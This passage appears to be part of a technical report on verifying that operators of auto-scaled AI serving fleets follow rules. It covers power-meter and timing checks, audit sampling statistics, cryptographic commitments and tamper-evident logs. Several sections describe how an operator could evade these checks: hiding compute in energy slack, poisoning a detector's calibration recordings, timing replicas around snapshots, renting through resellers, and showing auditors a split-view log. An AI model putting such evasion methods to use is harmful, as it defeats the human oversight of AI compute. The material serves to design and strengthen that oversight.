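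A machine that stays on could instead prove that it is idle by doing a timed test. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending a GPU large matrix multiplications that occupy both its arithmetic units and its memory. A GPU takes almost the same time to do them on every run, so a late answer suggests that it was busy with something else. A cheaper or distant machine would be unlikely to match that time. A replica that runs for ten minutes could still start and finish between tests. One test at a random moment in each hour would coincide with such a replica about one time in six.

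### How much work fits into a declared hour

Hidden work can also run during declared hours. If a chip serves few requests, a second program can use its spare capacity while the declared hours stay correct. The auditor therefore has to work out how long the declared work should have taken.

Baker and colleagues' first method assumes that the operator worked efficiently:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

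Declared operations are the calculations that the reported requests needed, and utilization is the share of the chip's theoretical peak that a well-run server would reach. Suppose the auditor estimates utilization at 30%, but the operator's replicas reached only 24%. The formula then accounts for only 24 ÷ 30 = 80% of the declared 25,500 hours, or 20,400. The remainder grows from 3,300 to 8,400 hours, although the operator has hidden nothing.

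Utilization is hard to estimate because it varies widely. Baker and colleagues put the range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Honest operators fail the check if the estimate is too high, and an efficient cheat gains spare hours if it is too low. Auto-scaling probably makes the estimate worse, because an autoscaler keeps replicas below full load so that users get fast answers. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what is achievable in practice and helping inefficient operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. The auditor could also base the estimate on the operator's own target load, though an operator with something to conceal would then have a reason to set a low target.

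### What power meters can add

A power meter gives the auditor a measurement that does not pass through the operator's software. Baker and colleagues' second method uses it to estimate total operations by multiplying the energy drawn at each moment by the chip's operations per unit of energy. Inspectors would have to secure the meter against tampering and look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

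The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing this variation allows. The energy limit is

hidden operations ≤ [(e_high − e_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ e_hidden

Here e_high and e_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly take, and e_hidden is the least that a hidden operation could take. The spare overhead is the uncertainty in how much the chip draws for anything other than computing. On Nvidia A100 chips, with the declared number format known, Kimpson and colleagues measured a high of 2.19 and a low of 1.10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per declared operation, and 0.51 for the hidden operations that used the least energy. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers.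 A cheat can therefore run the declared work at 1.10 picojoules per operation, let the auditor believe it took 2.19, and use the difference to run about two hidden operations for each declared one, if the machine has time to run them.

With both limits applied, a meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This ceiling is theoretical, but Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. The ceiling falls to 0.059 if the auditor can re-run the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and makes favourable assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead. No method for verifying the clock speed is ready to deploy yet.

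Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the limit to a whole facility. Even if 0.059 applied to the example fleet, it would allow about 1,700 hidden machine-hours a day, more than 100 times the violation. Power meters are better for checking that idle machines are idle than for counting operations.

### Recognizing a workload from its power draw

Baker and colleagues' third method compares the pattern of power use with what the declared work should produce. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 with a current probe clamped to its supply cable. He recorded the chip as it idled, read prompts and generated answers, then trained a detector on those recordings alone to flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between declared work and hidden training, with a median delay of three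 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That false-alarm rate is based on a single event, so it is very uncertain. If it held for each of the 9,600 chips in the example fleet, the auditor would receive about 26,000 false alarms a day.

The detector also depends on an honest and complete set of recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which an auditor would notice at once. Corrupted recordings are more dangerous. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second stretches of the recordings. Adding 18 stretches of training to these was enough to make the detector miss one form of hidden training, and it caused no extra alarms on declared work. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recording and later test the detector with work that it should flag.

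In an auto-scaled fleet, those recordings would have to include start-up. Loading weights and compiling a model probably draw power in a different pattern from serving requests, and the example fleet goes through start-up 9,000 times a day. Kimpson tested one small model under steady conditions and did not measure how the recordings would grow for an operator with many models and varying load.

Meters at the entrance of a data centre are easier to install, but they measure the combined power use of all the machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Other loads with a similar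 rhythm also set it off.

This research is mostly about telling whether a chip is training a model or serving one. The ninety replicas served a model, as declared, and differed only in not running a small classifier beside it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a power trace can reveal the missing classifier, and a trace from a whole data centre almost certainly could not.

### Gaps with innocent causes

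An auditor who looks for gaps in an auto-scaled fleet will find some every day. Kimpson compares an alarm from his detector to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which does not prove a breach. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration.

Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous findings. The auditor first asks for clarification. If the answer is not enough, the auditor investigates the suspicious machines or staff more closely, such as by checking more of them. It can then ask for more intrusive access, up to reading the operator's code. In extreme cases, it can demand that the operator pause some or all of its computing clusters. The burden of an investigation gives operators a reason to keep good records.

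For the example fleet, a sensible rule would treat a specific mismatch differently from general idle time. If a key request has no matching orchestrator entry, the operator should be able to explain it, because it concerns one replica at one time. Nobody can explain 3,300 idle hours one by one, so the auditor has to accept some unexplained idle time, and an operator can hide replicas within that allowance. A tolerance of 5% would leave 1,440 machine-hours a day, enough for 8,640 ten-minute replicas.

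Measurements alone cannot determine the tolerance. According to an article in War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The article also warns that outage records can reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A company may likewise hesitate to share its full crash history, even when doing so would explain its gaps.

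Some machines that appear idle will have done work unrelated to AI, such as a physics simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator move such jobs to other kinds of processor, or let the auditor classify the jobs from their code or data traffic.

### Capacity rented from a second cloud provider

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows about all the machines. Suppose the autoscaler reaches the limit of 1,200 and rents sixty machines from a second provider for half an hour. They supply 30 machine-hours, twice as much as the violation used. If the operator doesn't declare them, the account still balances, because the first provider's bill, inventory and meters are accurate for its own machines. War on the Rocks calls splitting a run across firms or jurisdictions "an accounting and attribution problem", because each firm may hold correct records of its own part.

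The second provider's machines still need the image and the weights, so an image store or key service would receive requests from addresses that match no declared machine. The operator would also have to pay the second provider, so an auditor can ask for a list of all cloud accounts and compare it with the company's payments. This should work well when a careless operator has forgotten to list an overflow account. An operator trying to hide machines could evade these checks by copying the weights out once and renting through a subsidiary or a reseller.

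Cloud providers could help by sharing what they know about customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the capacity that providers supply to each customer, and rate them as moderately effective but not yet in use for export controls. They also propose stricter identity checks that search company filings for hidden owners. A provider would need both the audits and the identity checks to notice that two customers are the same operator, and it would have to compare its findings with competing providers.

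Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, because the auditor has to know about all of them. The approach they find most promising is to secure the weights so well that they cannot leave a data centre, and then to monitor that data centre closely. This would prevent secret overflow to a second provider, but it would also prevent legitimate overflow. The operator would need enough machines of its own to meet peak demand, and most of them would sit idle for most of the day.

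## Choosing which instances to check

An auditor with a complete list of the day's 10,000 replicas can rarely examine them all by hand. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,667 hours, while a random sample of 300 would take 50. The chance of finding at least one of the ninety replicas that ran without a classifier depends heavily on how the auditor picks those 300. Of two common-sense methods that take the same amount of work, one finds such a replica about 93% of the time and the other about 16%.

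### Five things to sample

An auditor can sample instances, moments, requests, configurations or chips. A configuration here means one combination of image, weights and settings, and thousands of replicas may share it.

| Unit | What the auditor needs first | Share that breaks the rule in the example fleet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | A complete list of replicas | 90 of 10,000, or 0.9% | Easily misses one bad replica, however long it runs |
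| Moments | A view of everything running at a given time | 10 minutes to 15 hours of the day, or 0.7% to 62.5% | Easily misses a short violation |
| Requests | A complete log of requests | About 0.06%, if all replicas are equally busy | Favours long-running replicas |
| Configurations | A list of every configuration in use | One of two, or 50% | Relies on each instance having run what the operator declared |
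| Chips | An inventory, and chips that record their own work | 8 to 720 of 9,600, or 0.08% to 7.5% | The chip may have kept no trace |

Two of the ranges depend on timing, since the ninety replicas could have run one after another on one eight-chip machine or all at once on ninety machines.

The unit to sample also depends on the rule being checked. Any single request can violate a ban on certain users, so the auditor has to sample requests. The classifier in the example is on or off for a replica's whole life, so the replica is the natural unit to sample.

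### How many draws it takes

Suppose a share p of the items on a list break the rule. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p. If the auditor puts each item back before drawing again, the draws are independent, and k draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the example fleet, p is 0.009, and 300 draws give 1 − 0.991^300, or about 93%.

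Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same formula to records of the data that enters and leaves a data centre. They calculate that if 0.1% of records are misreported, 3,200 draws have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The formula does not depend on the number of records, so 3,200 draws work as well for a billion records as for a million if the same share is misreported.

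In practice an auditor would not examine the same replica twice. If m of the N items are bad, the first draw misses with probability (N − m)/N, the second with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Liu and Tsai give the result for checking parts of a model file, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) ÷ C(N, k)

With 300 draws this gives 93.6%, hardly better than drawing with replacement. The difference grows when the sample covers much of the list, as it must when violations are rare.

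| Replicas that break the rule, out of 10,000 | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 90 | 326 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Spot checks are weakest against a single violation. If one of N instances is in violation, checking k of them at random finds it with probability k/N, so checking 300 of 10,000 instances finds it 3% of the time. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer recomputing a whole model file, where possible, to checking random pieces of it.

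Longer audit periods cause a similar problem. The example fleet starts 3.65 million replicas a year. If the violation happened on only one day, 300 draws from the whole year would have about a 0.7% chance of finding it. The chance of detection stays the same for a longer list only if the number of violations grows in proportion, which it doesn't when the mistake lasts one day.

A clean sample also doesn't rule out violations. If an auditor draws 300 replicas and finds none that broke the rule, they can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all replicas did, which still allows nearly a hundred bad replicas a day. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) advises plant inspectors of the same limit: sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that infestation is below some level. It describes 99% confidence as common for plants meant for planting, and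 80 to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers.

These figures assume that the auditor recognizes a bad replica after drawing it. Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022), who study nuclear inspections, treat detection as depending on both selecting a bad item and identifying it with a test. If the test identifies a bad replica with probability d, p in the formula becomes p × d. A test that misses half the bad replicas would lower the 93% to about 74%. How well an auditor can test a replica that no longer exists depends on the evidence it left.

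### Length bias

An auditor without a list of replicas might pick a random moment of the day, choose at random among the replicas running then, and repeat this 300 times. This method favors long-running replicas. Every replica running at a given moment has the same chance of being chosen, but one that runs for 24 hours is available at 144 times as many moments as one that runs for ten minutes, so the auditor is 144 times as likely to draw it.

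The chance that one draw hits a bad replica is therefore close to the bad replicas' 0.06% share of running time, and 300 draws have about a 16% chance of finding a violation. On average, about 282 of those draws land on long-running replicas and 18 on burst replicas, whereas an even sample of 300 from the list would contain about 270 burst replicas.

Statisticians call this length bias. It also affects samples of requests, because longer-running replicas serve more requests. To reach a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check about 5,100 random requests but only 326 replicas from a complete list.

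Weighting removes the bias from estimates. The auditor divides each replica's contribution by its lifetime, so in the example a burst replica counts 144 times as much as a long-running one. The 18 burst replicas then represent 90% of the weighted sample, which matches their share of the fleet. To compute the weights, the auditor must know the full lifetime of every replica in the sample, including the time it runs after the sample is drawn.

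However, weighting does not improve detection. If none of the 18 burst replicas is bad, giving them more weight cannot reveal the ninety that the auditor never drew.

Stratified sampling solves that problem. The auditor divides the fleet into groups, here long-running and burst replicas, and decides in advance how many to draw from each. With 250 draws from the burst replicas and 50 from the rest, the chance of catching at least one of the ninety is about 92%. This works without a complete list if the auditor can identify burst replicas while they run and their number stays fairly steady. In a real fleet, lifetimes vary continuously, so the auditor would have to choose the boundaries between groups. An operator who knew those boundaries could keep a forbidden replica running just long enough to fall into the group with fewer checks.

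Length bias is sometimes useful. If a rule limits hours of use, a replica that runs longer can contribute more to a violation, so it makes sense to check it more often. Financial auditors similarly select items in proportion to their monetary value. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, accepts this as a form of random sampling in *AS 2315*.

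### Snapshots and clustered violations

An auditor with automated access could record the settings of every running replica at once. If a program did this at a random minute of each hour, it would make about 25,500 checks in a day. Of these, 24,000 would be repeat checks of the same 1,000 long-running replicas. The other 1,500 or so would each cover a different burst replica, out of 9,000 that day, because each burst replica runs for only ten minutes and so has a one-in-six chance of being recorded.

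If the ninety bad replicas are spread through the day, the snapshots will almost certainly catch some of them. Even if each replica independently had a five-in-six chance of being missed, the chance of missing all ninety would be less than one in ten million. But if all ninety run during the same ten minutes, the chance that a snapshot is taken in that window and catches any of them is only about one in six.

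Violations in an auto-scaled fleet will probably be clustered. The autoscaler starts many replicas together when demand rises, so if a careless operator uses the wrong settings file, the error would affect a whole batch. An operator who cuts corners by dropping the classifier at peak load would also concentrate violations in time.

The hourly schedule has a further weakness if the operator can detect snapshots. After a snapshot at 14:05, the operator knows that the next won't come before 15:00. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the day's 24 moments independently of one another, so that earlier snapshots don't help the operator predict the next. This lowers the chance of catching a ten-minute cluster from about 17% to 15%. Snapshots every ten minutes would catch every ten-minute replica, but an operator who learned the schedule could end each forbidden replica after nine minutes.

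The timing of violations matters if the auditor draws whole days, but not if the auditor draws individual replicas from a complete list. An auditor who examines all 120,000 replicas from twelve random days of the year has about a 3% chance of including the one day with the violation. Drawing the same number of replicas from across the whole year raises the chance of finding the violation to about 95%. Pests in a shipment are often clustered too, and NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* has a separate method for calculating sample sizes in that case.

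### When the operator chooses the arrangement

An operator determined to hide a violation will arrange it so that the auditor's method is likely to miss it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, plan for this. They first decide how much missing material would matter. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA then sets the probability of finding at least one falsified item if that much is missing. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who empties as few containers as possible, because fewer falsified items are harder to find.

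The usual approximation for the sample size in such inspections is

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/m))

where β is the accepted chance of missing all m falsified items. For 10,000 replicas, ninety violations and a 5% chance of missing them, it gives 328, compared with 326 from the exact formula. The comparison of the two methods found that in every case relevant to nuclear inspections, the exact calculation saves at most three items.

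In the example fleet, an operator following the same logic would put all 15 forbidden hours into one replica. The table compares this with the two earlier arrangements.

| Method | Ninety replicas spread over the day | Ninety replicas in the same ten minutes | One replica for 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 draws from a complete list | 93% | 93% | 3% |
| 300 draws by random moment | 16% | 15% | 16% |
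| One snapshot of the fleet in each hour | Almost 100% | 17% | 100% |

An auditor who combines draws from the list with hourly snapshots has at least a 93% chance of detecting each of these arrangements. A single bad replica that runs for ten minutes would still escape both methods about four times in five.

The IAEA first decides how much forbidden use would matter. Most AI rules don't include this step, so the auditor has to plan for a single violation, which under the formula means checking nearly everything.

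### Fixing the list before the draw

If the operator prepares the records after the auditor has drawn a sample of 300 from 10,000 replicas, it can look up which of the 300 ran without a classifier and falsify only those records. Preventing this requires the operator to commit to all 10,000 records before the draw. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes a record, so that any later change is detectable.

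Before the draw, the operator hashes each replica's entry and sends the auditor all 10,000 hashes, which total only about 320 kilobytes. After the draw, the operator hands over the 300 selected entries, and the auditor hashes them again to confirm that they match the hashes it received. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the auditor likewise receives only hashes at first and can later demand the data behind any of them.

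The hashes must cover the evidence as well as the replica IDs. If the operator commits only to a list of IDs, it can still rewrite the logs and settings for the selected replicas. It must also commit before it has had time to alter the records.

A careless operator has no reason to alter anything, so the commitment mostly protects against the operator cleaning up its records later. A corner-cutting operator can no longer tidy the 300 records that the auditor will read. An operator determined to hide the violation must now falsify all ninety entries in advance, without knowing which ones the auditor will check. If it does, the hashes will still match, so the auditor also needs a test that can expose a false entry.

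The auditor and the operator may each distrust the other's choice of sample. The operator wants to steer the auditor away from bad replicas, and the auditor might use the draw to read commercially sensitive records. They can produce a random number that neither controls:

1. The operator and the auditor each choose a secret random number.
2. Each sends the other a hash of its number.
3. After both hashes have arrived, each reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
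4. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ.
5. A public program uses the result to pick the 300 entries, and either party can repeat the selection.

If the operator chose 1011 and the auditor 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one of them chose at random, the other cannot influence the outcome. In practice, the numbers would be much longer, so that nobody could find them by trying every possibility against the hash. Without the hashes, whoever revealed second could pick a number that gave the result they wanted.

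Cankaya and colleagues use this "coin flip" to overwrite parts of network messages in which an operator might hide information, but it works equally well for choosing a sample. However, the party that reveals last learns the result first and can refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. The audit rules should therefore treat an operator's refusal as a failed audit and not allow a second draw.

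### Sampling while replicas keep starting

Some evidence disappears when a replica shuts down, so the auditor may have to choose which replicas to check before the day is over. At noon, the day's total could still be 8,000 or 12,000, so the auditor cannot number all the entries and draw 300 of them.

Reservoir sampling solves this. The auditor keeps the evidence from the first 300 replicas. When replica number i arrives after that, the auditor keeps its evidence with probability 300/i and, if so, discards the evidence from one of the 300 replicas already in the sample, chosen at random. The 600th replica has a 50% chance of entering the sample, and the 10,000th has a 3% chance.

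Every replica has the same chance of being in the final sample. Replica i enters the sample with probability 300/i. Each later replica j displaces a given member with probability (300/j) × (1/300) = 1/j, so that member stays with probability (j − 1)/j. The product of these probabilities from replica i + 1 to the last replica, N, is i/N. Replica i is therefore in the final sample with probability (300/i) × (i/N) = 300/N, which does not depend on i. In the example fleet, the auditor would collect evidence from about 1,350 replicas during the day and discard all but 300.

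A simpler method selects each replica with a fixed probability, say 3%. The sample size then varies, usually between about 265 and 335 for 10,000 replicas, and the chance of catching at least one of the ninety violations is again about 94%. On a busy day the sample grows with the fleet, which takes more work than a reservoir but keeps the chance of catching at least one of a given number of violations constant.

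With either method, the operator must not learn which replicas the auditor has selected while they are still running, because an operator that knew at start-up could switch the classifier on for those replicas alone. The operator should commit to each replica's evidence when the replica ends, and the two parties should reveal the random number for that batch only afterwards. Kubernetes deletes events after an hour by default, so a draw at the end of each hour would come too late for some events unless the operator had copied them elsewhere.

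### Checking every configuration instead

The 10,000 replicas in the example use one image, one set of weights and two settings files. If each entry on the list includes hashes of these, a program can separate the entries by configuration in seconds, into one group of 9,910 and one of 90. The auditor then reads the two settings files and finds the violation with certainty, without sampling any replicas.

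This works only if each instance ran the configuration the operator declared for it, and confirming that requires attestation or some other link between the two. The careless operator's records would probably show the debugging file, since nobody tried to hide it. The corner-cutting operator forges nothing, so its list would show the second file too, if it still exists. An operator trying to deceive the auditor would list all 10,000 replicas under the approved settings, and the auditor would see one group with no apparent problems.

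When the auditor can check every configuration, sampling replicas is still useful for testing whether the operator's declared settings are true, rather than for finding out what they are. For example, the auditor can re-run some of a sampled replica's recorded outputs.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, already relies on this approach for containers. FedRAMP (2021) requires the operator to give each class of image an identifier and to trace every running container back to its image. An independent assessor approves the automated tools that deploy the images and the way the operator secures them, but need not validate every container. The operator may run only containers whose images it has scanned for vulnerabilities within the past 30 days. It should also change settings by replacing the image, never by editing a running container.

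This kind of check would probably miss the example violation, because an inventory organized by image would list the whole fleet as one entry. For an AI rule, the identifier would also have to cover the weights and every settings file.

FedRAMP's reasoning also depends on having few configurations. Its *CSP Vulnerability Scan Requirements Using Sampling* pairs sampling with strict control over changes and "a very short list of standard system images". An operator that writes a separate system prompt for each of 5,000 customers has at least 5,000 configurations. The auditor would then have to sample those configurations too, or use a program to check that each prompt contains the required passages.

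### What auditing standards prescribe

Several rules in auditing standards for accounts and payment systems suit short-lived instances, and one of the most useful covers missing evidence. When an auditor is testing whether a company followed its own controls and cannot examine a selected item, the PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily count it as a deviation. If an auditor of AI systems applied this rule, an operator could not benefit from letting a replica's logs expire. The auditor would also have to consider why the evidence was missing.

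The PCAOB also wants the selection method to be able to select items from any part of the audit period, which is a reason not to check only one convenient week. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection. That would rule out sampling only from replicas whose logs survive.

The sample sizes used in financial auditing are less suitable. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who can tolerate deviations in 5% of cases finds none in a sample of 60, and may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. This is consistent with the formula, which gives 60 draws about a 95% chance of finding at least one deviation when the rate is 5%. In the example fleet, however, 5% would be 500 replicas a day, and 60 draws would include at least one of the ninety only about 42% of the time. Financial auditors can accept such a margin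 because a lapse in a control often causes no error in the accounts, whereas a replica without its required classifier has already broken the rule.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) leaves the sample size to the assessor's judgement, but requires assessors to select from the complete population without influence from the company under review. The sample must include every type and combination of system in use, and assessors must draw a different sample for each assessment. The sample can be smaller if the company manages all its systems through one standard process, but the assessor must first verify that the process works and enlarge the sample if it doesn't. A sample of one can be enough for an automated control if the assessor has confirmed that it works.

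The PCI Security Standards Council's *Is sampling allowed in PCI DSS v4.x?* describes testing a representative sample and testing the full population as valid options. The council also encourages assessors to test everything when a program can do so quickly. In the example fleet, the auditor would do best to use both methods, with a program comparing all 10,000 settings hashes and people examining a sample in depth.

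Guidance written for AI is less specific about how many items to check. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) directs auditors to secured images, deployment templates and automated rules that enforce approved settings. For software development, it directs them to inspect samples of items such as code, scan reports and deployment records, but doesn't specify how many.

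One bad replica disproves the operator's claim, but the auditor should keep investigating after finding it. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether a deviation was careless or deliberate. In the example, the settings hash of one bad replica would let the auditor find the other 89, and the history of the settings file might show who changed it.

### From sampling chips to sampling records

Early proposals for verifying compliance with AI rules focused on chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold in memory, for inspectors to retrieve later. Developers would keep records of their training runs to explain those weights, and authorities would track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips.

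The idea suits large training runs, which Shavit was writing about. If a hidden run used 1,000 of the example fleet's 9,600 chips, a sample of thirty would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The inspector would find the run if that chip had saved a snapshot while taking part in it.

The ninety replicas would be much harder to find this way. If they ran one after another on a single machine, a random sample of 300 chips would include one of that machine's eight chips only about 22% of the time. That chip would also need to have saved a snapshot while a bad replica was running. Even then, the inspector would see the approved model's weights, since only the classifier was missing.

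Later work kept the random sampling but also looked for evidence outside the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that operators may have to replace insecure chips, but note that they could add external devices to some existing hardware. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing such devices on the links between a data centre and the outside world to hash all passing traffic. The auditor could then sample those hashes at any time, even long after the replicas that sent the data had shut down. Nobody has yet tested the full design in practice, and the operator would have to store all the hashed data for as long as the auditor might ask for it.

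Sampling traffic has the same length bias as sampling requests. If each replica in the example fleet produced traffic in proportion to its running time, 3,200 draws would include data from at least one of the ninety replicas about 85% of the time. The same number of draws would find a 0.1% violation rate 96% of the time.

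## What logs can and cannot prove

An auditor who samples 300 replicas from a committed list relies on logs, because those instances have already shut down. How much the auditor can conclude depends on whether the log entries are true, whether anyone has altered them, and whether any are missing. Cryptography can provide strong proof, with little computation, that entries have not been altered. It gives some help in detecting missing entries, but almost none in establishing whether entries are true.

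If the operator writes "classifier on" for the ninety replicas that ran without one, those entries are false. If it writes "off" in June and changes that to "on" in July, it has altered true entries. If it writes nothing, the log is incomplete. An auditor who confirms that every hash and signature is valid may have ruled out only the July edit.

### What each instance should record

| Field | Why the auditor needs it |
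|---|---|
| Unique ID and serial number | To tell replicas apart and notice gaps |
| Machine and region | To check the place, and to find entries that contradict each other |
| Hash of the image | To identify the software |
| Hashes of all weights, including adapters | To identify the model |
| Hash of the settings, with the classifier's version and mode in plain text | To identify the safeguards |
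| Permitted tools and networks | To check what the model could reach |
| Start and stop times | To know which rules applied |
| Hash of a separate list of requests and callers | To check the users, who change with every request |
| Number of requests served, screened and blocked | To check the settings against what happened |

The record should include the classifier's mode because a safeguard can be present and still block nothing. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026), the documentation of a program that checks AI agents' use of tools, lists three modes. In "enforcing" mode, the program blocks a forbidden call. In "advisory" mode, it logs the call but lets it through, and in "silent" mode, it neither logs nor blocks it. A record that contained only the policy's hash would look the same in all three modes.

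Counts of served and screened requests help for a similar reason. A replica that served 240 requests and screened none had no working classifier, regardless of what its settings file contained.

A replica has to send its records to the log before the orchestrator destroys it. It can send its identity, hashes and settings as soon as it has loaded them, and wait for confirmation that they were logged before it accepts a request. It can only send the stop time and the counts when it shuts down, within the 30 seconds that Kubernetes allows by default. A replica that crashes never sends these, but its start record survives.

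If a new replica must wait for the log to confirm its record before it starts work, the autoscaler cannot add capacity while the log is unreachable, even when users need it. The operator could let replicas store their records locally during an outage, but a replica that shuts down before the outage ends would lose its record.

### Hash chains

A hash chain links each record to the one before. The logging program hashes every new record together with the previous hash:

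h₁ = H(record 1)
h₂ = H(record 2, h₁)
…
h₁₀₀₀₀ = H(record 10,000, h₉₉₉₉)

In a hash-chained log, each record's hash is computed from the record and the previous hash, using a function such as SHA-256. Changing record 5,000 therefore changes its hash and every hash after it. An auditor who already holds the last hash can detect the change by recomputing the chain. Akmon's *Trust and threat model*, which documents a recorder for agent sessions, describes a verifier that does this by rehashing everything and following the chain to its final event.

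The check can reliably detect edits only if the auditor has their own copy of the last hash. An operator who holds the only copy can edit record 5,000 and recompute the 5,001 hashes from that record onward in well under a second on an ordinary computer. Signatures do not prevent this if the operator has the signing key. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* notes that anyone with the signing key for an ordinary software log can rebuild a valid chain afterwards.

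Chains are also clumsy for spot checks. To confirm that record 1 belongs to the chain, the auditor needs the 9,999 records after it.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that an auditor can check one record with very little data. The logging program builds it as follows:

1. It hashes each record.
2. It takes these hashes in order, two at a time, and hashes each pair together.
3. It repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. A hash without a partner moves up a level unchanged.

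In a tree of four records with hashes A, B, C and D, the program computes AB = H(A, B) and CD = H(C, D), and then the root, H(AB, CD). An inclusion proof shows that the tree contains a particular record. For the record behind C, the operator gives the auditor that record, D and AB. The auditor hashes the record to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, hashes AB with CD, and compares the result with the root.

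Each level has about half as many hashes as the one below it, so the example fleet's 10,000 records lead to a single root hash after 14 steps. A proof for one record therefore takes up to 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a billion records, a proof would need at most 30 hashes.

Before an audit sample is drawn, the operator can commit to the whole day's records by sending one 32-byte root instead of 10,000 separate hashes, which take 320 kilobytes. Proofs for the 300 chosen records add at most about 134 kilobytes. Microsoft runs a log of this kind and has the verifier recompute the root from the record and the proof before checking the root's signature. A program that skipped this step could trust a value that the log service had simply supplied.

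The auditor can also check that records have only been added to the log, not changed or removed. Suppose the log had three records yesterday and has four today. The operator supplies AB, C and D. The auditor checks that H(AB, C) equals yesterday's root, then computes CD from C and D and checks that H(AB, CD) equals today's root. If both match, the first three records are the same as before. For a log that grows from 5,000 records to 10,000, this consistency proof takes at most 15 hashes.

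### Witnesses and timestamps

These proofs compare a log with a root, so the auditor needs to know that the root is the right one. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a log's operator can cheat without breaking any hash. In a split view, the operator shows different logs to different readers, for example 10,000 records to the engineers and 9,910 to the auditor. In a rollback, the operator restores a copy from before 14:00 and continues from there, omitting the ninety replicas.

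An outside witness makes it harder for the operator to rewrite the log or show different versions to different auditors. The witness keeps the latest root, asks for a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and signs the new root only if the proof holds. It can do this without seeing the records. The auditor accepts only roots that the witness has signed. The auditor can also require signatures from several witnesses, in case one colludes with the operator.

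How often the witness signs is what matters for ten-minute replicas. If it signs only at midnight, the operator has ten hours to rewrite the record of what happened at 14:00. Signing every minute cuts that to at most a minute, and the day's 1,440 roots take up only about 46 kilobytes.

The witness can also date records. If it includes the time in its signature on a root, every record under that root must have existed by then. If a replica copies the witness's latest signed root into its start record, it must have written that record after the witness published the root. Together, the two dates show when the record was written to within a minute or two, without relying on the operator's clocks. They do not show when the replica ran, because the operator could write the record an hour after the replica started.

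Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out SCITT, an internet standard for logs of this kind. Whoever makes a statement signs it and submits it to a log service, which checks it against its entry rules and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone with the log service's public key can check the receipt offline. The standard is for software supply chains, but several 2026 proposals adapt it to AI agents. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, has the operator sign the records and an independent custodian keep the log, with entry rules that cover the hash chain, timestamp order and gaps in the sequence. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, define a format for recording the conversations. Both proposals are drafts without formal standing.

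### Finding entries that nobody wrote

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not whether other records are missing from it.

Serial numbers help a reader detect missing records. In the system that Shiina and colleagues built, the log numbers each user's records consecutively. To retrieve all of a user's records, a reader sends a fresh random number, and the log service signs it together with the latest serial number, n. The reader then checks that every position from 1 to n is filled. The fresh random number keeps anyone from replaying an older answer with a smaller n.

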